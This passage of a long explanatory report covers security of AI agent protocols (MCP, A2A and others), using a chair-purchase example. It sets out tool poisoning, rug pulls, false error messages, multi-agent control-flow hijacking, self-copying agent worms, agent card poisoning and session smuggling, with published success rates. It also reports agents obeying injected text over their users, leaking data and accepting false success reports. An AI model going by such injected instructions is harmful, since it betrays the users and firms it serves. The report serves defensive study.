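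The client was a script with no language model in it, so these figures don't estimate how often real agents call the wrong provider. Most of the results follow from the selection rule, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would produce. By the same logic, an attacker that listed nine copies of its tool would receive about 90% of the calls. The experiment does show that the client could choose a provider only by order, wording or chance. The attacker didn't need to break into a machine, intercept traffic or defeat encryption.

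Anbiaee and colleagues propose signed identities that link each tool to its provider, but leave the design to future work. For now, a host can keep its own list of which server may supply which tool, much as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* recommends. Either measure would send the payment to the right company, but wouldn't help with the currency converter, because the employee chose the rival's server and the agent correctly connects to it.

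The experiment is part of a wider comparison of MCP, A2A and two less common protocols for communication between agents, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). In Agora, agents agree on how to communicate by exchanging documents that describe a protocol. ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identifier and supports end-to-end encryption. Anbiaee and colleagues considered twelve weaknesses across setup, operation and updates. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, counting a product of 6 or 9 as high risk.

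For the operation stage, they rated MCP and Agora high risk overall and A2A moderate. ANP was strongest on identity but had mixed results elsewhere. For updates, all four had medium to high risk. After an update, for example, a server might keep privileges it should have lost, or someone might reinstall an old version with known flaws.

These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on data from real incidents. At least one is out of date, since the analysis treats A2A's agent cards as unsigned and publishers can now sign them. The ranking is also of limited use for choosing a protocol. MCP connects agents to tools, while the other three mainly connect agents to each other, so the company couldn't simply replace MCP with ANP.

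### Instructions in the description

Tool poisoning takes effect before the agent first calls the tool, so asking the user to approve each call comes too late to prevent it. The title of Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) refers to this.

*MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by the agent security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated the attack in Cursor, an AI code editor. The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a note. Its description contained hidden instructions to read two private files and copy their contents into the note. One file held login details for other MCP servers, and the other held an SSH key, which gives its owner access to remote computers. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server.

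Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key. The tool's own code only had to receive an argument, as any tool does, because the agent had already found and copied the files.

In another test, the agent had a trusted email tool from one server and a malicious addition tool from another. The addition tool's description included a false technical rule that all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*, because one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. The rival could do the same with its currency converter, which would make the buyer's agent a confused deputy again.

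A hostile instruction can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool description that takes effect only when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation up to that point. The trigger can also be a pattern in the data, such as the format of a password for an online service, so that the attack runs only when there is something worth stealing. A few sums would not have triggered such an attack, so the employee who tested the currency converter would have seen nothing wrong.

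### A change after approval: the WhatsApp demonstration

Even an employee who read the whole description might be safe only for a day. In a *rug pull*, a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, combined a rug pull with shadowing. The researchers used Cursor again and didn't name the model. The attack went as follows:

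1. The user connected the agent to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could list chats and send messages. The user also connected it to the attacker's server, which offered a fact of the day. That tool's description was harmless, and the user approved it.
2. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description for the same tool. The new text contained false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent was supposed to use a particular phone number as the recipient and include the results of any earlier chat listing. The user received no notice of the change.
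3. The user asked the agent to send a short greeting. The agent called the trusted WhatsApp tool, but gave it the attacker's number and added the chat history to the message.
4. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed a phone number and what looked like a short greeting. Once the user approved, WhatsApp delivered the message to the attacker.

The attack relied only on the model reading the description of the attacker's tool, so the agent never had to call it. For the same reason, isolating the attacker's server code from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped.

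WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and the attack did not break that encryption. But the agent had made the attacker the recipient, so the encryption protected the stolen history in transit. The message was also technically authentic, since it came from the user's own account through the trusted tool.

User approval failed to stop the attack because the dialog made it hard to notice. Someone who relies on a contact list may not recognise a wrong phone number, and the stolen history was so far to the right of the greeting that the user would have had to scroll to see it, with no visible scrollbar. A dialog that showed the contact's name and the full message would probably have exposed the attack to a user who read it carefully.

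In the demonstration, the agent could send only the chat history already in its context, so it had to have listed the chats earlier. Invariant Labs gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack worked in a popular program in April 2025, but not how often it would work there or with other models.

To guard against rug pulls, Invariant Labs recommends *pinning*. The host stores a hash of the description that the user approved and compares it with the hash of each later version. If they differ, the host can block the tool until the user has reviewed the change. This would have flagged the second WhatsApp description, although the user would still have had to spot the problem. Pinning can't detect whether the description was already misleading when the user approved it. It also can't detect changes to code on the provider's own server if the description stays the same.

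### Extra arguments, false errors and hostile results

Some attacks need no hidden instructions. The currency converter could have a required field for the buyer's maximum price, with rounding given as the reason in its description. If the agent fills in the field, the rival learns the $140 limit. Zhang and colleagues call this an *out-of-scope parameter* because the tool doesn't need the information for its stated purpose.

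The rival can also keep the description clean and put its instructions in the results. In a *false error*, it reports that the call has failed and that the agent must do something else before the call can succeed. This easily misleads agents because genuine errors often contain useful corrections. Zhang and colleagues also tested *user impersonation*, in which the rival disguises the result as an urgent new request from the user, and *tool transfer*, in which it tells the agent that the tool has moved and directs it to another tool, which carries out the attack.

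A legitimate tool can still return hostile text, as the search tool did with the rival's web page. Invariant Labs added such a test to its WhatsApp post two days later. The attacker ran no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the chats, it read the message and followed its instructions, which leaked the user's contacts.

The researchers found this slightly harder than poisoning a description. Their original text didn't work, so they had to make the message imitate the format of the chat list around it. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions, perhaps because developers train them to rank instructions by source. Descriptions are also more prominent in the model's context. One result in MCP Security Bench also suggests that the source matters.

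### Borrowing the user's model

Most MCP requests go from the client to the server. In *sampling*, the server instead sends the client a prompt, and the client runs it on the user's model and returns the answer. This lets a tool that summarises documents work without its own model, but the user pays for the output of a prompt that the server wrote.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious tool for summarising code and tested it in an unnamed coding assistant. In one test, the tool hid a request for a story in the prompt it sent to the model. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense, but the user saw only the summary because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it.

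The tool also got the model to include an instruction in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, so the instruction continued to affect the model after the call had ended. Unit 42 used a harmless instruction that made the assistant answer the user's later questions in pirate speak. In another test, a hidden instruction led the model to write a file to the user's computer. The model mentioned the file within the summary, where the user was unlikely to notice it. Unit 42 points out that other programs may show more of the output or have better safeguards.

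The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated sampling. MCP's maintainers say sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but that new software shouldn't adopt it. The Agentic AI Foundation advises servers to call a model provider directly instead. A server that does this uses its own account, so it can't spend the user's quota, but it can still put hostile instructions in its descriptions and results.

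### How often the attacks worked

MCP Security Bench provides success rates for most of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They altered 304 working tools from a public platform to make 405 malicious ones. They then combined the tasks, malicious tools and six harmful goals into 2,000 tests. The agents called real tools through MCP, and the researchers checked whether the agents had changed the workspace, for instance by altering a sensitive file.

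The tests covered twelve attack types, seven of which combined two methods. The table gives the average success rate across the ten models, and the rate for GPT-5 alone:

| Attack | Average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope parameter | 77% | 99% |
| User impersonation | 46% | 0.3% |
| False error | 39% | 1% |
| Instructions in the description | 20% | 49% |
| Instructions in retrieved data | 20% | 30% |
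| Description + user impersonation | 56% | 55% |
| Description + false error | 53% | 49% |
| Tool transfer + out-of-scope parameter | 54% | 75% |
| Boast + out-of-scope parameter | 43% | 86% |
| Boast + user impersonation | 32% | 0% |
| Boast + false error | 30% | 1% |
| Imitated name + false error | 15% | 0% |

The highest average, for out-of-scope parameters, is less alarming than it looks. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the parameter is the name of the agent's language model. That name is much less sensitive than a price limit or a password, so an agent that reveals it might still refuse to reveal a secret.

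GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in a malicious tool's results, but followed those in descriptions about half the time. This fits Invariant Labs' suggestion that models give descriptions more authority. In the benchmark, the descriptions were in the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions. GPT-5's 30% rate for retrieved data fits less well. However, that figure is rough, because every model's rate for that attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 tests per model.

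The average success rate for poisoned descriptions also combines very different results across models. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less than 5% with GPT-4o-mini and every Llama and Qwen model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. Across all the attacks, the models compared as follows:

| Model | Released | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
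|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 53% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 47% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 47% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 37% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2025 | 27% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 23% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 20% | 34% |

The correlation between the last two columns is strong, at about 0.8, although ten models are a small sample. Part of the link probably arises because an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the harmful action, and a model that completes a third of its ordinary tasks will probably fail at many harmful ones too. The Llama 3.1 models may therefore have low rates more because they are less capable than because they are cautious.

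GPT-5 is the main exception, since it completed 84% of its tasks and attacks succeeded against it less often than average. A more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable, at least to attacks through tool results. The newest models in the benchmark came out in August 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the attacks would succeed against later models.

Zhang and colleagues also combined safety and usefulness into a score, the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53. They then added a filter, a small language model trained to spot risky tool interactions. The filter cut the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but also cut task completion from 57% to 49%. GPT-5's score fell to 0.47 because the filter blocked few additional attacks and interfered with many ordinary tasks.

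### Scanning tools before anyone installs them

A directory could try to catch malicious tools before users install them. To test how well this works, Hu and colleagues had language models write 100 malicious tools for each of 13 behaviours, including stealing files, deleting records and tying up the processor. They also inserted this code into 5,727 real tools. They ran a sample of 130 by hand, and every tool did its advertised job while also carrying out the attack.

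Safety training didn't prevent models from writing malicious tools. The commercial models tested included GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A working malicious tool cost between one and three cents on average.

Hu and colleagues ran six scanners on both sets of malicious tools and on 1,147 real projects that they treated as harmless. VirusTotal, Bandit and Semgrep are general security products, and the other three are specifically for agents' tools. Averaging the published rates over all behaviours and project categories gives these results:

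| Scanner | New malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Cisco's scanner raised few false alarms and found 95% of the new tools that sent the agent's data to a remote address, but it found none that tied up the processor. Stolen data is the greater worry for the currency converter, so this scanner would be more useful there than its average suggests.

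Hu and colleagues report that the six scanners combined were 81% accurate, the best result in their comparison. But about 86% of the samples were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have scored higher. In a real directory, most tools are probably harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 projects were malicious, the combined scanners would catch perhaps 8 or 9 and also flag about 650 harmless ones. Some of the projects labelled harmless in the study could have been malicious, but two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

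Scanners that read code don't help if the directory doesn't have the code. The rival might run the currency converter on its own server and publish only its address and description. The directory could still call the converter and check the answers, but like the employee, it would get correct exchange rates.

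## How does a harmful tool result pass from one agent to another?

Suppose the company splits the chair purchase among four agents instead of relying on one that both reads web pages and sends email. A research agent searches the web and has no other tools. An analysis agent runs small programs to compare quotes, and a mail agent writes to suppliers. An *orchestrator* divides the task among the other agents, decides which one acts next, and reads their reports.

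After the split, the research agent can read strangers' pages but can no longer send anything out. It still has to tell the orchestrator what it found, though, and its report can include the rival's text.

### How a report becomes a trusted input

Suppose the rival's page says that quotes are valid only after the buyer has registered its price limit at a certain email address. The text could then travel as follows:

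1. The search tool returns the page, and the research agent reads it as the result of a tool call.
2. The research agent writes a report. It lists the prices and adds that buyers must register their limit first.
3. The orchestrator receives this as a message from the research agent. Nothing in the report separates the sentences that came from the page from those the agent worked out itself.
4. The orchestrator plans the next step and tells the mail agent to register the $140 limit.
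5. The mail agent receives an instruction from the orchestrator, whose instructions it is supposed to follow.

The research agent may have summarised a page accurately, as its job requires, without obeying anything written there. Even so, the agent in charge has now issued a stranger's sentence as an order.

Signing the report wouldn't help, because the signature would only show, correctly, that the research agent sent it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about three studies of attacks that spread between agents, in which the attacker never needed access to the channels because the compromised agent passed the text on through its normal interface.

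One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 attacks on it, using 50 texts for each. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three. Hostile text in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and hostile text in messages between agents in 31%. When they added signatures and a record of each message's origin, the rate for messages fell to 2.8%. They explain that injected instructions "cannot forge valid signatures".

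That explains why signing would stop a message that an outsider slips into the channel, but not why it would stop an agent that has absorbed hostile text, since that agent signs with its real key. It also doesn't quite fit the numbers. Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of the four attacks in this group. The fourth, which floods the receiving agent with text, had succeeded 28% of the time, which alone would keep the group's average at 7%. The record of origins may have contributed to the drop, but they didn't test it separately. With signing alone, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time.

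### Changing which agent acts next

In the example so far, the rival wanted one particular email. A more ambitious attacker can try *control-flow hijacking*, which uses hostile content to change which agents or tools a multi-agent system calls next. The main study of this attack is *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025).

A multi-agent system can be pictured as a graph, with the agents as points and the channels between them as lines. A task follows a path through the graph, and the orchestrator usually picks the next agent. The channels carry both data, such as the price of a chair, and coordination metadata, such as whether a step succeeded, what went wrong and who should act next. Conventional software keeps the two apart. A web server, for instance, reports whether it found a page with a numeric code that is separate from the page's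 text, so the page's author can't change the code by editing the text. Agents that communicate in ordinary language put data and metadata in the same text, so someone who controls the data can write text that looks like metadata.

The attack passes from one agent to another through a false error message. In the chair purchase, the rival's page might display a message that its price list failed to load and that the reader has to run an attached file to see it. The research agent can't run files, so it reports the problem to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's job is to get past problems, so it sends the file to an analysis agent that can run code. That agent then runs the rival's program on the company's computer.

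Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov attacked orchestrators from three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. The user's request was harmless, and a trial counted as a success if the attacker's code ran. Averaged across models, hostile web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, and some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the code every time. Earlier styles of prompt injection almost never worked. The models are more than two years old, so the gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative than the exact success rates.

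Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) reproduced the attack in another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. A user asked for a summary of a web page, and the page led the web agent to pass the code on it to another agent, which ran it. Trail of Bits gives no success rates. Its other demonstrations show that the hand-over can also happen later. In one, a page made to look like a list of user preferences contained an instruction for the web agent to pass any code it saw to the code agent without asking. The web agent saved this instruction in its memory. When the user later asked about a different page, on birds, the web agent passed on the code it found there.

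Another demonstration used a loop between the agents. The code agent ran a program that published a web page containing further hostile instructions, and then sent the web agent to read it.

A false report of success can be as useful to an attacker as a false error. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent to free up disk space with an add-on whose script supposedly had a safe mode but contained destructive commands. The orchestrator listed the add-on's files without reading the script and gave the whole job to another agent, which ran the script and reported recovering 476 MB. The orchestrator accepted the report without asking anyone to check it. This is a single case, but the orchestrator's mistake is easy to make because rechecking every report would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

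### Why one agent's refusal is not enough

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov found that the hijacking worked even when individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection. According to Trail of Bits, it also worked when an agent explicitly recognised the text as unsafe. This is possible because a refusal binds only the agent that made it. If the research agent declines to run a file and says so, the orchestrator may treat the reply as a failed step and look for another agent that can complete it.

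The agent that acts may also have less reason to be suspicious. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models to install malware using a command from the user, from white text hidden in a document, or from another agent that had read the document. They found 17 models vulnerable to the user's command, 15 to the document and all 18 to the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused the command in the document but ran it when another agent passed it on.

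For the 100% figure, a model counted as vulnerable if the command succeeded even once. Each model faced six versions of the command, with up to three runs of each, so a model that failed once in 18 runs scored the same as one that failed every time.

The experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that models trust fellow agents more than they trust people. The agent that ran the malware had only one job, to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and it received the command without the persuasive text around it. It may have obeyed because of its role, or because nothing in the request looked like an attack. A fairer test would have a person send the same bare command to the same agent. The reason makes little difference to the company, because its analysis agent would be in the same position either way.

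### OMNI-LEAK: stealing data from behind an access control

An obvious defense is to restrict what each agent can access. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system with such restrictions. An orchestrator directed two agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. If the person asking lacked permission, the database agent couldn't read the private table or even learn that it existed.

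An attacker without permission therefore can't get the social security numbers by asking for them. Instead, the attacker writes an instruction into a department's name field in the public table. When someone with permission later asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the poisoned field and fetches the numbers, which that person's permission allows. It then tells the orchestrator that the numbers must go to an address for "audit logging", and the orchestrator has the email agent send them. The access control works as designed, but the database agent has become a confused deputy. The orchestrator and the email agent complete the theft without reading the poisoned field.

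Naik and colleagues wrote ten such attacks, each in two versions. In one, the attacker knew how the private table was laid out, and in the other the attacker had to guess. They combined these with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and repeated every combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. The table shows how many questions it took on average to produce one leak, with the range across database sizes:

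| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the table's layout helped only somewhat, and a bigger database didn't help at all. The failed attacks were still noticeable, though, because GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack, but only 62% to 78% with the poisoned field in place. Users might well have complained about the wrong answers before the data leaked.

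Even a low leak rate adds up if the instruction stays in the database. Naik and colleagues estimate that at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days. That relies on strong assumptions, namely that people ask 100 questions a day, all of them have permission, and every question involves the poisoned record. The rate is also an average, so if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 500 questions is about 63%.

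Naik and colleagues also tested systems that mixed the models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the agents below it, the system leaked about once every 6 to 16 questions, although Claude had leaked nothing when it filled every role. They explain that GPT-4.1-mini reworded the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text that reached Claude did not look suspicious. When GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator and Claude ran the agents, leaks were rare or absent. A cautious orchestrator therefore protects the system less well than a cautious agent at the point where outside text enters.

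### Text that copies itself

In these attacks, the hostile text travels until the code runs or the email goes out. It can also include an instruction to pass itself on. Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari (2024) with first showing that a malicious prompt can copy itself from one language model agent to another, like a computer virus. An early worm of this kind, Morris II, spread through email assistants.

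*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw agents can join group chats with people and other agents. Each agent reads its own file of standing instructions whenever it starts.

In the simplest version, an infected agent welcomes a newcomer to the chat and tells it to add a few steps to the file it runs at every restart. If the newcomer agrees, one of those steps tells it to pass the same text to other agents. If the newcomer hesitates, the infected agent argues with it. The infected agent can also ask the newcomer to paste in the edited file, then check it word for word. A second version spreads a link to a web page, and a third recommends a malicious add-on.

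Across 2,250 trials on five models, 63% of attacks completed the whole cycle, meaning that the text was in the file, the harmful step ran and the agent tried to infect others. The rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Letting the infected agent try three times instead of once raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82% overall.

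Some agents refused to run the harmful step, which protected only their own computers, but still spread the text because doing so looked like ordinary conversation. This was most common with Kimi-K2.5.

The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five steps. Infections spread through add-ons lasted an average of 4.8 steps, because every agent received an identical package. Those spread through text that each agent had to rewrite averaged only 3.0 steps. The wording became weaker as agents rewrote it, so that a "coordinator directive" became a "peer suggestion". Rewording can therefore hinder an attacker, although in OMNI-LEAK it hid the attack from the next agent.

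Zhang, Wei and colleagues also project that a worm like this could infect most of a population of 40,000 agents within several rounds of contact. They assume that every agent regularly meets five others and that all agents are about equally easy to infect. The experiments ran on one isolated machine with default settings, and the researchers set up the first infection by hand. The results are evidence that such a worm can spread over a few steps, but much weaker evidence of how far it would spread among real users.

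Not every system passes hostile text along. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), injected text mostly failed to spread through a group chat of agents running Llama 3 8B, a small and old model. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark with 1,356 test cases for six multi-agent systems, suggests that a system's resistance depends on its agents' roles and the rules for their interaction as well as the shape of its network.

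### When the agents have different owners

OpenClaw agents usually belong to different people, but in the AgentWorm study, the researchers ran all the agents. The chair purchase is more complicated because the buyer and supplier want different things.

Suppose the supplier's agent also searches the web and reads the rival's page. The hidden text causes the agent to add a line to its next bid telling the buyer to confirm its price limit at the rival's address. The signature on the bid is valid and the supplier is honest, but the buyer can't see that the line came from the rival's page. Vetting the supplier wouldn't have helped much unless the buyer had also vetted everything the supplier's agent reads.

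There is little evidence on this setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that serve different people and communicate through an A2A-style system. One common failure it lists is "zero verification", in which agents accept one another's assertions and denials without checking them independently. Agents also looked for other agents to consult only when their task instructions told them to, even though a directory was available, which makes a second opinion less likely. The study catalogued failures and didn't test attacks, so it doesn't show how often a hostile line in a bid would work. It suggests that the buyer's agent wouldn't check the line unless someone had told it to.

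### Is this a distinct kind of attack?

A sceptic could say that this is ordinary prompt injection carried out in more steps. Trail of Bits calls control-flow hijacking "a variant of prompt injection", and Naik and colleagues attribute OMNI-LEAK to a single indirect prompt injection. On this view, a model that reliably ignored instructions in tool results would solve the problem for any number of agents.

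Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov argue that hijacking differs from ordinary injections because it targets the coordination between agents. Their best evidence is that hijacking succeeded about half the time on systems where ordinary injections almost always failed, and that it didn't require any single agent to be vulnerable to those injections. Paul and Nandy go further, saying that such a failure "cannot occur in single-model systems".

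Tests in MCP Security Bench showed that false errors also fool agents working alone. Part of the gap that Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov measured may therefore come from better-written text, which would also have worked better on a single agent. Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of using several agents would require testing the same text and tools on one agent and then on several.

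Naik and colleagues tested the database agent alone and then behind an orchestrator. In both setups, the attacker tried to copy the private data into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 questions alone and once every 42 to 63 with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked alone, but leaked once every 78 to 500 questions with an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with an orchestrator. Adding an agent therefore changed the risk, often for the worse, but testing the single agent didn't predict the size or even the direction of the change.

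More recently, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on MultiAgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests for multi-agent systems. The model resisted every attack without any added defence, but the paper warns that this may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains, rather than general immunity. That caution seems right, because attacks succeeded against all 13 models in a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In that competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on agents, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

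*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also tested CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from, on models that did fall for the attacks. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the attacks' success rates to nearly zero. Every attack that still worked used what the paper calls boundary laundering, in which data derived from a hostile source loses its record of origin when one agent passes it to another.

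The sceptic is right that hijacking has the same cause as any other prompt injection, which is confusion between instructions and data. But a company that tested its research, analysis and mail agents one at a time would have missed the remaining failures, because they arose between agents that each had their own protection.

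## How do agents check who is asking and with what authority?

When a supplier's agent receives an order for 2,000 chairs, the supplier wants to know which agent sent it, whether a person at the buying company asked for it, and whether that person allowed the agent to agree to this price. Secure protocols can identify the sender quite reliably. They provide much less evidence of the person's request and permission, because a language model turns the person's instructions into the message.

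### One order, from the manager to the database

Suppose a purchasing manager logs in and tells the buyer's agent to buy 2,000 chairs for at most $140 each. The buyer's agent sends an order to the supplier's agent over A2A. The supplier's agent then uses MCP to call its own company's order database, which reserves the chairs. Each party sees different evidence:

| Party | What it can verify | What it takes on trust |
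|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | The manager logged in | Every instruction in its context reflects the manager's wishes |
| Supplier's agent | The order came from software that holds the buyer's credentials | The manager wanted this order at this price |
| Order database | The supplier's agent has permission to create orders | A buyer really placed this order |

If text on a web page leads the buyer's agent to order 20,000 chairs instead, every check in the middle column still passes. Those checks cover authentication and *authorization*, which determines what the sender may do, but not *delegation*, in which one party gives another part of its authority, ideally with limits that others can check.

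*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides agents' communication into exchanges with users, with other agents and with the environment, which includes tools. The chair order involves all three. The researchers also attacked test systems that used MCP and A2A, and concluded that attackers can do severe damage with little effort.

### Choosing an agent by its card

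Before the buyer's agent can order anything over A2A, it has to find a supplier. Each agent publishes its card at a standard web address. The calling agent's software fetches the cards it knows about and shows their names and descriptions to the model, which picks an agent for the task.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows how an agent can win a task with a dishonest card. A security consultant set up a host agent and four dummy agents, including a currency converter and a rogue. The rogue's card claimed it could do everything well and told the host always to pick it. When the consultant asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the model's written reasoning identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but the model chose the rogue. The post reports only this one question and doesn't name the model, so it doesn't establish how often the trick works. An agent that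 wins a task this way receives the user's data and can send back a false answer.

A malicious agent can also hide longer instructions in its card. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes how these reach the host's model while it is planning the task. This is the A2A counterpart of tool poisoning. Unit 42 lists other attacks that carry over from MCP, such as changing a card after the host trusts it, or publishing one with a name very similar to a legitimate agent's.

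If the buyer already knows the supplier's key, signed cards prevent the rival from publishing a card in the supplier's name. But the rival can still sign its own card, under a similar name and with any boast or instruction it likes. The company would do better to keep a list of approved suppliers and their keys, and let the model choose only from that list.

Once the agents have found each other, A2A relies on ordinary web security. It encrypts the connection and uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) argues that this leaves too much to developers. According to the paper, A2A doesn't require short-lived credentials, narrow permissions, a second proof of identity before a payment, or the user's consent before an agent shares data. Developers can add these safeguards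 themselves, but another company's agent can't assume that they have.

### A known agent with a hidden aim

An agent with a genuine identity may still be malicious. Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls *agent session smuggling*, in which a remote agent slips its own requests into an ongoing A2A conversation. The researchers built a financial assistant that worked for a user and a malicious research assistant that the financial assistant consulted for market news.

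In one demonstration, the research assistant answered the request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered each one and gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant delivered the news but added "processing requirements", which led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary.

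The supplier's agent could do much the same to the buyer's agent. It might ask what budget it should plan around, then what other offers the buyer has received, and then whether anything above $135 needs the manager's approval. These questions are normal in a negotiation, so they are hard to filter out.

Unit 42 says the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A itself and that it hasn't seen anyone use the attack in practice. It gives no success rates. It also argues that MCP is less exposed, because most MCP servers run fixed code and remember nothing between calls. That fairly describes most servers, but an attacker who runs one can put a language model behind it and store records between calls.

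Unit 42 recommends signed cards, but notes that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It mainly advises having the user confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a phone notification.

### Replay and downgrade

An attacker can replay a tool call as well as a signed order. MCP's newest version, from July 2026, shows how. If a server needs more information partway through a task, it ends the call and gives the client a record of where the task stood. The client returns that record with the answer:

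1. The buyer's agent asks a payment server to send the supplier a $5,000 deposit.
2. The server asks for the manager's confirmation and attaches a record of the request.
3. The client returns the record with the confirmation, and the server pays.
4. An attacker who has copied the client's last message sends it again, and the server pays another $5,000.

An attacker would more likely copy the message from a log or a compromised relay than from the network, where encryption makes copying hard. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the returned record as if an attacker controlled it. When the record affects permissions or what the server does, the server must protect it against tampering. The server should also tie the record to the user and the original request, and make it expire quickly. But a copy of a genuine message would pass all those checks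 if it were sent before the record expired. The specification states this limit and requires servers that must act only once on a request to enforce that themselves, for example by remembering which records they have accepted.

A payment can also be duplicated by accident. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client that loses its connection before a reply arrives must resend the request under a new number. If the server had already paid, the second request looks like a new payment. The payment tool therefore needs its own way to recognise duplicates, such as an invoice number.

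In a *downgrade*, an attacker gets two parties to use weaker protection than both of them support:

1. The supplier's agent signs an offer of $130 a chair and sends it through a relay.
2. An attacker who controls the relay changes the price to $150 and deletes the signature.
3. The buyer's agent accepts the offer, because its software checks signatures when they are present but also accepts unsigned messages from older agents.

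The signature was sound, but the buyer treated it as optional. The usual remedy is to decide in advance which protections are required and reject any message that lacks them. Developers are often reluctant to do this because it also shuts out some honest agents with old software.

### Testing three protocols

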